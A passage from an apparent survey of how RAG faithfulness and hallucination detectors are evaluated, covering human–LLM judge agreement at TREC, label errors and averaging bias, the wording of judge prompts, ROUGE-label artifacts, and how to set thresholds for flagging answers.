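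Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, found an even stronger ceiling effect in a system that answers questions from the Danish National Encyclopedia. Three annotators rated 100 answers for faithfulness from 1 to 5, and Qwen3-32B rated them with a single prompt instead of calculating a share of supported claims. The annotators' average rating was 4.78, and the model's was 4.82. The mean absolute error was 0.18 points, and the Spearman correlation between the model's ratings and the average human ratings was 0.59.

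The annotators hardly agreed with one another on faithfulness. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for more than two raters and for ratings on a scale, was 0.01:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict. Hussain and Nielbo attribute the low alpha to a ceiling effect, arguing that even consistent annotators would score near 0 if almost every answer received the same rating. This is wrong if the ratings vary at all. Suppose two annotators each give 90 answers a 5 and 10 answers a 4. If they give the same 10 answers a 4, alpha is 1. If only one answer gets a 4 from both, they still agree on 82% of answers, but alpha is about 0.005. The ceiling therefore makes alpha sensitive to a few ratings, and a value of 0.01 means the annotators did not consistently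 give their lower ratings to the same answers.

The correlation of 0.59 is surprisingly high given this disagreement, because an average of unrelated ratings should be mostly noise. Two annotators may have given almost everything a 5. Most of the variation in the average would then come from the third annotator, and the model's scores would mainly be correlated with that person's ratings. The annotators agreed more on whether an answer addressed the question (alpha 0.50). The average rating there was 4.18, and the correlation between the model's scores and the human ratings was 0.78.

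Systems are also hard to compare when their scores cluster near the maximum. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports faithfulness scores between 0.893 and 0.902 for all its retrieval strategies, with overlapping confidence intervals. The highest score, 0.978, went to a version that received no passages. The study used DeepEval's default score, which penalizes only contradictions.

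### Human and model judgments at TREC

The largest comparison comes from the 2024 RAG track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Research teams submitted systems that answered questions and cited a passage for each sentence. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human judges with GPT-4o on 10,907 pairs of a sentence and its first cited passage, drawn from 45 submissions and 36 questions.

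The judges chose between full, partial and no support. This task differs a little from RAGAS scoring, which checks single claims against all the retrieved passages. For 22 questions, the human judges did not see GPT-4o's labels. The table gives each combination of labels as a share of all pairs. Four of the nine cells are derived from the published totals.

| Human label | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full | Total |
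|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 13.7% | 15.1% | 5.9% | 34.7% |
| Partial support | 2.8% | 11.9% | 9.8% | 24.5% |
| Full support | 1.5% | 8.9% | 30.4% | 40.8% |

GPT-4o's labels matched the human labels for 56% of pairs, a kappa of about 0.33. GPT-4o's labels were more lenient. Of the pairs that people labeled as having no support, GPT-4o gave the same label to about 40% and labeled 17% as fully supported.

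For the other 14 questions, the human judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The judges may have accepted its label when they were unsure, and the questions were also different, so the increase doesn't show that GPT-4o was more accurate on those questions.

Thakur and colleagues then gave each system two scores, counting full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0:

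weighted precision = total support / sentences with a citation
weighted recall = total support / all sentences

An answer with one partly supported sentence, one fully supported sentence and one without a citation has a precision of 1.5/2 = 0.75 and a recall of 1.5/3 = 0.5.

GPT-4o and the human judges ranked the systems similarly, although their labels often differed. Kendall's tau was above 0.79 for both scores, whether or not the people had seen GPT-4o's labels. Without ties, a tau of 0.79 means the two judges put about 90% of pairs of systems in the same order. Their scores for individual answers agreed much less closely.

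Averaging removes many of the random differences between the judges. The systems also varied widely, with human precision scores from below 0.2 to nearly 0.8, so most pairs were easy to order. The ordering was less reliable for systems with close scores. For example, people gave two submissions from the same team precision scores of 0.777 and 0.709, while GPT-4o gave them 0.846 and 0.861, reversing their order.

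A correlation also doesn't reveal a constant bias, because a judge that adds 0.1 to every score changes neither the correlation nor the ranking. Across all pairs with independent human labels, the average support was 0.53 according to people and 0.64 according to GPT-4o. A developer who sets a minimum of 0.6 would accept the GPT-4o average but reject the human one.

The human labels were sometimes wrong too. Thakur and colleagues asked another person to judge 537 pairs on which the first human judge and GPT-4o had disagreed. For pairs that the first judge had labelled without help, the new judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the first judge 31% of the time. The first judges had sometimes missed a supporting statement in the middle of a passage, or apparently relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o sometimes gave partial support to a sentence just because its theme matched the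 passage, or overlooked a detail at the end of a sentence.

This favors GPT-4o in the disputed cases, but it is based on one additional judge. That person labelled half the pairs as fully supported, while GPT-4o's most common label was partial support and the original judges' was no support. The three sets of labels seem to reflect different standards for how much support is enough.

The next edition of the track used longer, more complex questions. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) describe the same three levels of support, with GPT-OSS 120B as the automatic judge alongside NIST's human assessors. They also had a group of language models do a different task, rating the relevance of retrieved documents. As in 2024, the models' rankings of whole systems closely matched people's, while results for individual questions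 varied more.

### Ranking systems and finding bad answers

In this invented example, three systems answer the same four questions. People rate each answer's faithfulness from 0 to 1, and an automatic check also scores it.

| Question | System A: people | System A: score | System B: people | System B: score | System C: people | System C: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
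| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| **Average** | **0.9** | **0.9** | **0.8** | **0.8** | **0.6** | **0.6** |

The automatic averages equal the human ones, so the check ranks the systems in the same order as people do. Across the 12 individual answers, however, the Pearson correlation between the check's scores and the human ratings is −0.44. People rate three answers below 0.5: system B's answer to question 4 and system C's answers to questions 3 and 4. The check scores three other answers below 0.5. An operator who withheld every answer the check scored below 0.5 would therefore withhold three good answers and release all three bad ones.

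Real scores are rarely this perverse, but the TREC results show a milder form of the same difference.

Averages can also fail when the systems are similar. Levy and colleagues had two language models choose the more faithful answer in each of 123 pairs, covering 12 configurations. The resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of −0.36 with the RAGAS ranking, which is compatible with no relationship because there were only 12 configurations. The researchers had made the test hard by favoring pairs with nearly equal RAGAS scores, and 79% of the judgments were ties. No people rated the answers, so the result can't show which ranking was better, but it shows that small differences in RAGAS scores may disappear under another method.

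### Faithfulness and overall quality

A faithfulness score can work and still correlate poorly with human ratings if people rated something other than faithfulness. In *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, Brabant (2026) tested scores from four libraries (Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik) on a RAG system at the telecommunications company Orange. Employees wrote 96 questions in French about the company's documents, and GPT-3.5 answered them from five retrieved passages. Two evaluators rated the overall quality of the answers, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.85.

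| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Factual and relevant, with the right amount of detail |
| 4 | Factual, but with too little useful information or too much that is unimportant |
| 3 | Partly correct, or "I don't know" when an answer was available |
| 2 | Factually incorrect |
| 1 | Off-topic |

The four scores for faithfulness or hallucination correlated only weakly with these ratings. Brabant expected this, since the scores compare an answer with the retrieved passages, not with the correct answer that employees had written. A faithful answer can get a 2 for quality if the passage is outdated, or a 1 if it is off-topic. A correct answer from the model's memory can get a 5 even if the passages don't support it.

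The weak correlation therefore shows that these scores are poor substitutes for a rating of overall quality, but it is little evidence of how well they measure grounding. To test that, people would have to compare the same answers with the retrieved passages.

Scores that use the correct answer had an advantage in this test. RAGChecker's overall scores correlated very strongly with the human ratings, and METEOR, an older measure based largely on shared wording, did surprisingly well.

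The two criteria can also rank systems differently. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) describes a team's entry to LongEval, a shared test that includes answering scientific questions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than the team's pipeline on the official leaderboard. But on whether the cited passages supported the claims, GPT-5.5 scored 0.417 and the pipeline scored 0.758. The team concluded that the larger models answered mainly from their training when the retrieved text was poor. The pipeline was well suited to this measure because it included a step for correcting citations.

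Across 113 configurations, Levy and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.01) between the quality of the retrieved documents and the faithfulness score.

### Question difficulty and answer length

A high correlation can be misleading too. Brabant imagines a measure whose score is how easy a question is, estimated from the question alone. Its scores would correlate with human ratings because easy questions tend to get better answers. But every system would get the same scores, so the measure couldn't show which one was better.

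Something like this may have happened in the Orange study. RAGChecker's *claim recall* is supposed to measure whether the retrieved passages contain the necessary information. It correlated with the quality ratings at close to 0.7, while a direct count of how many words of the relevant text the system had retrieved correlated at only 0.35. Brabant suspects that claim recall partly reflects how difficult the question is, or how easy it is to extract the answer from the passages. The study can't separate these explanations because it tested only one system and so had only one answer per question.

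Brabant recommends including at least two systems and discusses two ways to calculate the correlation. The first compares each system's average score with its average human rating. The second calculates a correlation across systems for each question separately, then averages the results:

*r̄* = (1/*Q*) Σ_q corr(scores for question *q*, human ratings for question *q*)

The second method compares different systems' answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty can't produce a correlation. Earlier studies of other text-generation tasks found that this method also distinguishes better between measures. With only two systems, each question's correlation can only be 1, −1 or undefined. Adding systems gives a finer-grained result but requires more human ratings.

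Answer length may also affect the scores. Levy and colleagues had GPT-5.1 answer 50 questions from the same passages with a concise, a neutral and a detailed prompt. The last column of the table shows the scores after statistical adjustment for length.

| Prompt | Average length in tokens | Faithfulness | Faithfulness adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 40 | 0.823 | 0.714 |
| Neutral | 62 | 0.862 | 0.791 |
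| Detailed | 249 | 0.644 | 0.824 |

The detailed answers scored lowest before the adjustment and highest after it. Their lower raw score means that the judge rejected a larger share of their claims. Levy and colleagues explain the raw difference by the number of claims, since a short answer gives the judge fewer chances to find an unsupported one. But the score is the share of claims judged to be supported, so having more claims doesn't lower it on average. If 5% of claims are unsupported, the expected score is 0.95 whether an answer has two claims or twenty.

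That could be a real loss of faithfulness, because a model asked for more detail may run out of material in the passages and add its own. If so, the adjustment removes a difference that the score should show. It could also be an error by the judge, which may be worse at splitting or checking long answers. Human ratings of the same 150 answers would help decide between these explanations, but the study's human ratings cover a separate sample.

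## How reliable are the labels that detectors are scored against?

The labels that researchers use to score detectors contain errors. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are unfaithful, but the annotators notice only 24. A perfect detector flags all 30, but the six that the annotators missed count as false alarms, so its measured precision is 0.80.

If label errors have nothing to do with a detector's scores, they pull every detector toward chance by the same factor. Let α be the share of answers labelled wrong that are really right, and β the share labelled right that are really wrong. Then

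measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − α − β)

If the label error rates α and β are 0.2 and 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.90 appears as 0.78 and one of 0.70 appears as 0.64, so the better detector still ranks first. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that this order can reverse when the label errors and the detector's scores depend on the same thing, such as answer length.

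How often annotators make mistakes depends on the task. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) reports kappas of 0.94 to 0.98 between two annotators who compared models' answers with verified answers and supporting evidence. Individual annotators for Chen and colleagues were only about 77% accurate on TRIVIA+, which may be because long evidence probably makes the work harder. Annotators also miss errors. For *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), researchers used a language model to suggest further errors in an existing dataset and checked each suggestion themselves. This raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131, though the researchers couldn't decide whether some suggestions were errors.

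### Averaging bias

Most benchmarks define a summary as faithful only if every sentence in it is faithful, but many collect a single label for the whole summary. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether annotators apply this strict rule when giving that label or accept a summary that is mostly faithful.

A language model judges each sentence, giving 1 if the source supports it and 0 if not. The minimum of these scores represents the strict rule, under which one unsupported sentence fails the whole summary, and the mean gives partial credit. For a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67. If annotators follow the strict rule and the judge is accurate, their labels should correlate more closely with the minimum. If the labels correlate at least as well with the mean, the annotators were probably more lenient than the rule.

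An inaccurate judge could produce the same pattern. If the judge wrongly rejects 10% of supported sentences, the lowest sentence score in a faithful eight-sentence summary stays at 1 only 43% of the time (0.9⁸), while the mean barely changes. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how high the judge's error rate could be on each benchmark before the test stopped working. They then estimated the actual rates by labelling the sentences of 100 summaries themselves.

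The study used five open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters as judges. It also reviewed summaries labeled "faithful" that contained at least one sentence all five judges rejected.

| Benchmark | Judges for which the mean fits better | "Faithful" summaries that all five judges flag | Flagged sentences that the review confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN (news) | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
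| AggreFact-Other (mixed sources) | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm (reports, papers, meetings) | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval (news) | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear in the table. HaluEval gives the clearest statistical result because it has 20,000 summaries, but no annotator labelled them. The benchmark treats the news sites' own summaries as faithful and ChatGPT's deliberately altered versions as unfaithful. Some of the original summaries contain links or teasers for other articles, so the result shows flaws in those summaries and doesn't measure human judgment.

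On AggreFact-Other, the program that split the text produced so many fragments that the annotator couldn't judge 54% of the sentences. The error rates are also uncertain. On AggreFact-CNN, the judges' estimated error rates are 12% to 16%, below the test's limit of 17.5%. The paper states that the confidence intervals also stay below the limit, but their upper ends are 22% to 26% in its own figures.

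The manual review gives more direct evidence of labeling errors. In one confirmed error, a summary labeled "faithful" said a football team had won consecutive games against Arsenal and West Brom, but the article supported only the win over West Brom. Multiplying the last two columns gives a rough estimate of the share of "faithful" labels that are demonstrably wrong. It is between 1% and 2% on AggreFact-CNN but about 30% on AggreFact-Other. There may be more errors that at least one judge missed.

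The researchers did the review themselves. The review page hid the judges' verdicts, but it asked for labels only on flagged sentences, so a reviewer could tell which ones the judges had rejected. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the review is small, that the sentence labels come from language models instead of people, and that the results depend on the prompt, the sentence splitting and how each benchmark reduced its original annotations to two classes.

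They found a similar pattern inside single sentences. They split about 10,000 sentences, from two datasets with human labels for each sentence, into claims. The mean score across claims fitted the labels better than the minimum in all ten comparisons. They then reviewed 20 sentences that people had labelled faithful but all five judges had flagged, and confirmed an error in nine. One of the nine said that a resolution had passed unanimously, while the source said only that "the ayes have it".

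Annotators who seem to be "averaging" may instead be noticing errors and forgiving them, or missing them altogether. Suppose an annotator has a 60% chance of noticing each false sentence. A summary with one false sentence then passes 40% of the time, and a summary with three passes only 6% of the time (0.4³). The labels follow the mean even though the annotator is trying to apply the strict rule. Better instructions would help with forgiven errors, but missed errors call for sentence-by-sentence labelling or a second reading.

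### When a strict checker looks worse

If labels are lenient, a lenient metric can agree with them better than a strict one. For example, three answers might each make four claims. The evidence supports all four claims in the first answer, three in the second, which gets a date wrong, and one in the third. People might label the first two answers faithful and the third unfaithful.

| Supported claims | Human label | RAGAS score, passing at 0.7 | Strict check |
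|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | Faithful | 1.00, passes | Passes |
| 3 of 4 | Faithful | 0.75, passes | Fails |
| 1 of 4 | Unfaithful | 0.25, fails | Fails |

RAGAS matches the human labels on all three answers and the strict check matches them on only two, but only the strict check detects the wrong date. A developer who chose a metric by its agreement with these labels would choose RAGAS and miss the error.

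The RAGAS ratio can apply the strict rule if the threshold is set at 1, because with a perfect verifier, any lower score means that the answer contains an unsupported claim. But a developer who tunes the threshold to lenient labels will set it lower. This is an inference from the averaging result, since Zhang and colleagues did not test RAGAS.

Lenient labels also make results on LLM-AggreFact harder to interpret. Two of the benchmarks in the averaging study come from this collection, on which the best verifiers reach a balanced accuracy of about 78% to 80%. Some of the verifiers' apparent mistakes may be unsupported claims that they correctly flagged but annotators labeled as supported.

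### The wording of the criterion

Annotators can agree on labels that measure the wrong thing. Valjakka and colleagues had Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answer the same 300 questions, which gave 900 answers. One annotator labelled all 900 for factual correctness, comparing each with a short reference answer and looking up details that the reference didn't settle. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers. The two agreed on 90% of these, with a kappa of 0.81.

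Seven language models then labelled the same answers with different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference doesn't support, and ruled out outside knowledge. The correctness prompt counted only claims that contradict the reference or get a specific detail wrong. The table gives the range of kappas between these labels and the human labels across the three models that wrote the answers.

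| Judge | Faithfulness prompt | Correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 to 0.31 | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 to 0.53 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39 to 0.59 | 0.60 to 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 to 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.38 to 0.57 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21 to 0.38 | 0.43 to 0.61 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23 to 0.37 | 0.22 to 0.47 |

GPT-5.4's kappa of 0.02 comes from Mistral's answers. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the 300 answers, including 144 of the 147 that the annotator considered correct. This roughly follows the prompt, because Mistral tends to write long answers and a reference that is a single name supports almost nothing they add. With the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged only 28 of the correct answers, so it seems to have accepted true additions even though the prompt didn't allow them. The study doesn't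 establish why the two models differ.

The wording of the judge's prompt mattered more than the judge's capability. Changing the wording raised GPT-5.4's agreement with the human labels (kappa) by 0.47 to 0.60, while GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5-mini differed by about 0.02 at most when both used the correctness prompt. A more capable judge can even agree less with the human labels if it applies the wrong criterion more literally. An entailment model also applied the wrong criterion. It is designed to accept only what the reference implies, and at its usual threshold it rejected 94% of the correct answers.

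The correctness prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, which could have explained the improvement. To check this, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short and a structured prompt for each criterion and ran all four with GPT-5-mini.

| Criterion | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the reference | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Factual correctness | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Changing the criterion raised kappa by at least 0.30 in both formats. Adding structure made little difference to the correctness prompt's agreement with the annotator and lowered the faithfulness prompt's agreement.

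The judge model's capability still limits how reliable its labels are. With the correctness prompt, Llama-3-8B judged six simple test cases correctly but marked 117 of Mistral's 153 wrong answers as correct. All the judges also did worse on long answers. GPT-5-mini's kappa with the correctness prompt was 0.80 on complete answers and 0.53 on those cut off at the length limit. The second human annotator's kappa fell less, from 0.83 to 0.75.

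In RAG, the opposite mismatch can occur. If a benchmark is meant to measure faithfulness, a judge that accepts true claims the retrieved text doesn't support will mislabel some answers. Valjakka and colleagues collected no human labels for faithfulness, so their results can't show which judge would assess it best. They recommend checking any automatic labeller against a small set of human labels that use the intended criterion.

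### Labels from word overlap

Many studies of sampling checks have labelled answers by their wording. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order. If the sequence has ℓ words, the answer *n* and the reference *m*, the score is

ROUGE-L = 2ℓ / (*n* + *m*)

A study then counts an answer as correct if its score exceeds a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, give examples of answers that this method mislabels. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, one model replied with a 12-word sentence that named Jane Austen and gave 1813 as the year of publication. The reference was "1813", so the answer scores 2/13 = 0.15 and counts as a hallucination. Another model answered "23 episodes" where the reference was "24 episodes". That answer is wrong but scores 2/4 = 0.5, so it counts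 as correct at a threshold of 0.3.

When the reference is one word, an answer of six or more words cannot reach a ROUGE score of 0.3, even if it is correct. ROUGE labels therefore partly measure answer length. On NQ-Open, with no worked examples in the prompt, Mistral 7B's accuracy was 7.8% when scored by ROUGE and 39.0% when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers by meaning.

Janiak and colleagues scored the same detectors against both kinds of label. The table shows AUROC averaged over three question-answering datasets, again without worked examples. EigenScore measures how much sampled answers differ in the model's internal activations.

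| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, ROUGE | Llama 3.1 8B, judge | Mistral 7B, ROUGE | Mistral 7B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Average length of ten samples | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.864 | 0.645 |

With ROUGE labels, counting the words in one answer beat every detector in the table on both models, but most of that advantage disappeared with the judge's labels. EigenScore also scored lower with the judge's labels on both models, probably because it correlates strongly with answer length (0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, compared with 0.44 and 0.63 for semantic entropy).

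The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop in AUROC, from 0.852 to 0.584, for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open. That percentage is relative to the lower score; relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. Since an AUROC of 0.5 is chance, perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

The labels from GPT-4o-mini, the judge, have errors too. Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers, an unrepresentative sample chosen to include disagreements between ROUGE and the judge. Agreement with people was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE, and the other published figures show that these are kappas. Those figures also imply that people found about 35% of the answers wrong, while the judge flagged 46% and ROUGE 84%. The scores in the table use the judge's labels, not people's. The judge's rules also count refusals as hallucinations.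 With five worked examples in the prompt, Llama declined to answer 19% of the NQ-Open questions, and each refusal counted as an error that a detector should find.

### Simple baselines and earlier claims

Measures of length remained competitive in some settings even with the judge's labels. With worked examples in the prompt, the variation in length among Llama's samples had an average AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.773 for semantic entropy and 0.747 for EigenScore. With Mistral, the average length of the samples scored 0.713, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.694 for EigenScore. Both length measures require ten samples, so they save only the comparison step. The length of a single answer requires no extra computation and scored 0.671 for Llama and 0.693 for Mistral.

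Santilli and colleagues found less evidence that length helps detect wrong answers. They tested eight detectors on four models and four datasets, with seven ways of labelling answers. Length baselines did well under labels based on shared wording or text similarity, but came last when language models labelled the answers by comparing them with the references. On 450 answers rated by four people each, those model-based labels were the closest to human judgment. Both studies found that labels based on word overlap inflate the scores of detectors that track length. They differ on whether length is a useful signal in itself, which probably depends on how the prompt makes a model write when it is wrong.

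These findings affect some early results for sampling checks more than others. Santilli and colleagues report that Kuhn and colleagues used ROUGE-L in their 2023 tests of semantic entropy, so the AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA may be too high or too low. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 compare sentence-length answers with the expected ones, and labelled the claims in biographies by hand. SelfCheckGPT's original results also used human labels, so the problem with ROUGE doesn't affect them.

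Semantic entropy still outperformed perplexity when the ROUGE labels were replaced with better ones. The gap in average AUROC stayed at about 0.035 with Llama and grew from 0.045 to 0.142 with Mistral. Semantic entropy's own score fell with Mistral, but the wider gap strengthened the case for comparing meanings. EigenScore, in contrast, outscored semantic entropy only under the ROUGE labels.

Some researchers are now replacing similarity labels with a model's judgment. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) extends HalluShift, a detector whose developers labelled answers with BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity. *CrossHallu* uses GPT-4o to label answers instead, because BLEURT works poorly on Arabic and can miss valid paraphrases.

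Labels from a language model can distort the scores of some detectors more than others. On TRIVIA+, such labels greatly inflated the scores of LLM judges that used the same prompt as the labelling model. A sampling check is less prone to this inflation because it doesn't see the reference answer, but Santilli and colleagues warn that its score can also rise if the same model both compares the samples and writes the labels.

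## How should a score be turned into a decision?

To turn a score into a decision, an operator sets a threshold and chooses what happens to answers that fail it. The operator may flag a faithful answer or miss an unfaithful one, and how serious each mistake is depends on the use.

| Use | Effect of a false alarm | Effect of a missed error |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the answer | The user loses a good answer | The user gets an unsupported claim |
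| Rewriting flagged claims | A correct claim may become wrong | The claim stays as it was |
| Sending the answer to a person | A reviewer loses time | Nobody reviews the error |
| Comparing two versions of a system | Little, if equally common in both | Little, if equally common in both |
| Monitoring over time | Little, if the rate stays constant | Little, if the rate stays constant |

Suppose releasing an unfaithful answer does harm *M* and withholding a faithful one does harm *A*. If *q* is the probability that an answer is unfaithful, blocking it does less harm on average when

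*q* > *A* / (*A* + *M*)

If releasing an unfaithful answer is nine times as bad as withholding a faithful one, the operator should block any answer with more than a 10% chance of being unfaithful. But a detector's score is rarely that probability, so the operator needs labelled answers to measure how often answers with a given score are unfaithful.

### How many flags are right

The share of flags that are right depends on how common errors are. If π is the share of answers that are unfaithful, *R* the detector's recall and *f* the share of faithful answers that it flags, then

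precision = π*R* / [π*R* + (1 − π)*f*]

The table uses a recall of 0.86 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20, close to the results for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge that Chen and colleagues tested on RAGTruth.

| Per 1,000 answers | 5% unfaithful | 30% unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful answers flagged | 43 | 258 |
| Faithful answers flagged | 190 | 140 |
| Share of flags that are right | 18% | 65% |
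| Unfaithful answers among those passed | 7 of 767 (0.9%) | 42 of 602 (7.0%) |

If 5% of answers are bad, a reviewer reads more than five flagged answers to find one error. Blocking every flagged answer would withhold 190 good answers and stop 43 bad ones out of every 1,000 generated. For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 4.5%.

A weak detector can look good when most of the answers it checks are wrong. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), a detector with an AUROC of only 0.69 flagged 57% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones. Its precision was 85% because three quarters of the answers were wrong. If 5% of the answers were wrong, its precision would be 9%.

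Checkers of bibliographic references have the same problem. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested tools that look for made-up or inaccurate references and found false-alarm rates from 4% to 70%. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of the bad references and flagged 15.4% of the valid ones. If 1% of references were bad, only about 6% of its flags would be right. Kim and colleagues conclude that a person must check every flag, so the false-alarm rate determines whether such a tool is practical for a conference.

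### Setting a threshold

A higher threshold flags fewer faithful answers by mistake but misses more unfaithful ones. In this invented example, a detector checks 1,000 answers, 50 of them unfaithful, and flags any answer whose warning score is above the threshold.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Answers flagged | Errors released | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.96 | 0.40 | 428 | 2 | 11% |
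| Middle | 0.86 | 0.20 | 233 | 7 | 18% |
| High | 0.60 | 0.04 | 68 | 20 | 44% |

A hospital with enough reviewers might choose the low threshold. A general search assistant that withholds flagged answers might choose the high one.

To fill in such a table for a real system, the operator labels a random sample of its answers against their evidence and calculates both rates at each candidate threshold. The operator should then test the chosen threshold on a separate set of labelled answers.

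*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) describes how to set a threshold that catches a chosen share of unfaithful answers. The operator scores *n* answers known to be unfaithful, sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the score in position (*n* + 1)α as the threshold, where α is the acceptable miss rate. With 99 unfaithful answers and an α of 0.1, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score, and a new unfaithful answer has a 90% chance of reaching it. If the position isn't a whole number, the paper rounds it up, which can push the miss rate slightly above α. Rounding down avoids this.

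The guarantee holds only if new unfaithful answers resemble the labelled ones. It also doesn't limit false alarms, since a detector that flags answers at random can catch about 90% of errors by flagging 90% of all answers. Labelling also takes a lot of work. If 5% of answers are unfaithful, finding 99 of them means labelling about 2,000. Labelling only flagged answers would take less work, but the sample would leave out the errors that the detector misses.

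A threshold chosen on one dataset can fail on another because the scores are distributed differently, errors are more or less common, or the labels follow a different definition. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a detector that uses the internal activations of a different model from the one that generated the answer. At the default threshold of 0.5, its F1 was 0.763 on RAGTruth overall, but about 0.40 on answers from the two models that hallucinated in roughly 10% of cases. Part of this drop would occur with any detector, because F1 falls when errors are rarer. *Grounding Probes* concludes that a system with a different error rate needs its own threshold.

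Even the direction of a score can change. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, tested six detectors on 600 answers from four small open models, and hallucination rates differed 37-fold between subject areas. Three of the detectors, including semantic entropy and an LLM judge, gave correct answers higher warning scores than wrong ones. With these detectors, a threshold taken from a study of larger models would have flagged wrong answers less often than right ones. Even a small labelled sample could have revealed this reversal.

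The labelled sample should also come from real users' questions. Hussain and Nielbo studied when a search system needs a language model to rewrite or expand a query. Over 90% of queries appeared to need this step when the questions were model-written, but only 27.8% of real users' queries did. Their study covers retrieval, not hallucination detection, but a threshold tuned on model-written questions could be wrong for the same reason.

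### Rewriting flagged claims

Automatic rewriting avoids the delay of human review, but a false alarm can introduce an error. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) measured how often this happens. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini then compared each claim with passages retrieved from the guidelines, and the system rewrote those judged to be contradicted.

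A check of all 606 claims flagged on the first pass, across three runs and four retrieval settings, found that only 284 (47%) were true hallucinations. Another 235 were mistakes by the verifier, and the remaining 87 reflected differences between sources or guideline versions. Counting every flag as a hallucination would have roughly doubled the number reported.

Rewriting helped overall, reducing real errors in the final answers to 1.7%. The verifier still rejected 76 claims in those answers, but 27 of them were correct. Rewriting had introduced 17 of the other 49.

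A single run of the check caught 36% to 41% of the true hallucinations, while three runs combined caught 71% to 80%. However, running the check several times also produces more false alarms to rewrite. A clinician who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts estimated that 3.2% were wrong (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

### Comparing versions and monitoring

When an operator compares two versions of a system, the detector's mistakes shrink the measured difference between them. With the recall of 0.86 and false-alarm rate of 0.20 used above, a version with 5% unfaithful answers has 23.3% of its answers flagged, and a version with 10% has 26.6%, a difference of only 3.3 percentage points. With 1,000 separate answers from each version, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 3.8 points, so the operator could not be confident that the versions differ. Testing both versions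 on the same questions would usually narrow the margin.

The same arithmetic applies to monitoring. A rise in the share of answers flagged from 23.3% to 26.6% could mean that errors have doubled, or that the detector's false-alarm rate has gone from 0.20 to 0.235. The operator therefore needs to keep the judge and its prompt fixed, and rescore some old answers to check that their scores haven't changed. This matters especially when a company hosts the judge, because the company can change the model, which is why Kim and colleagues date their results for hosted models.

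### Correcting an average with human labels

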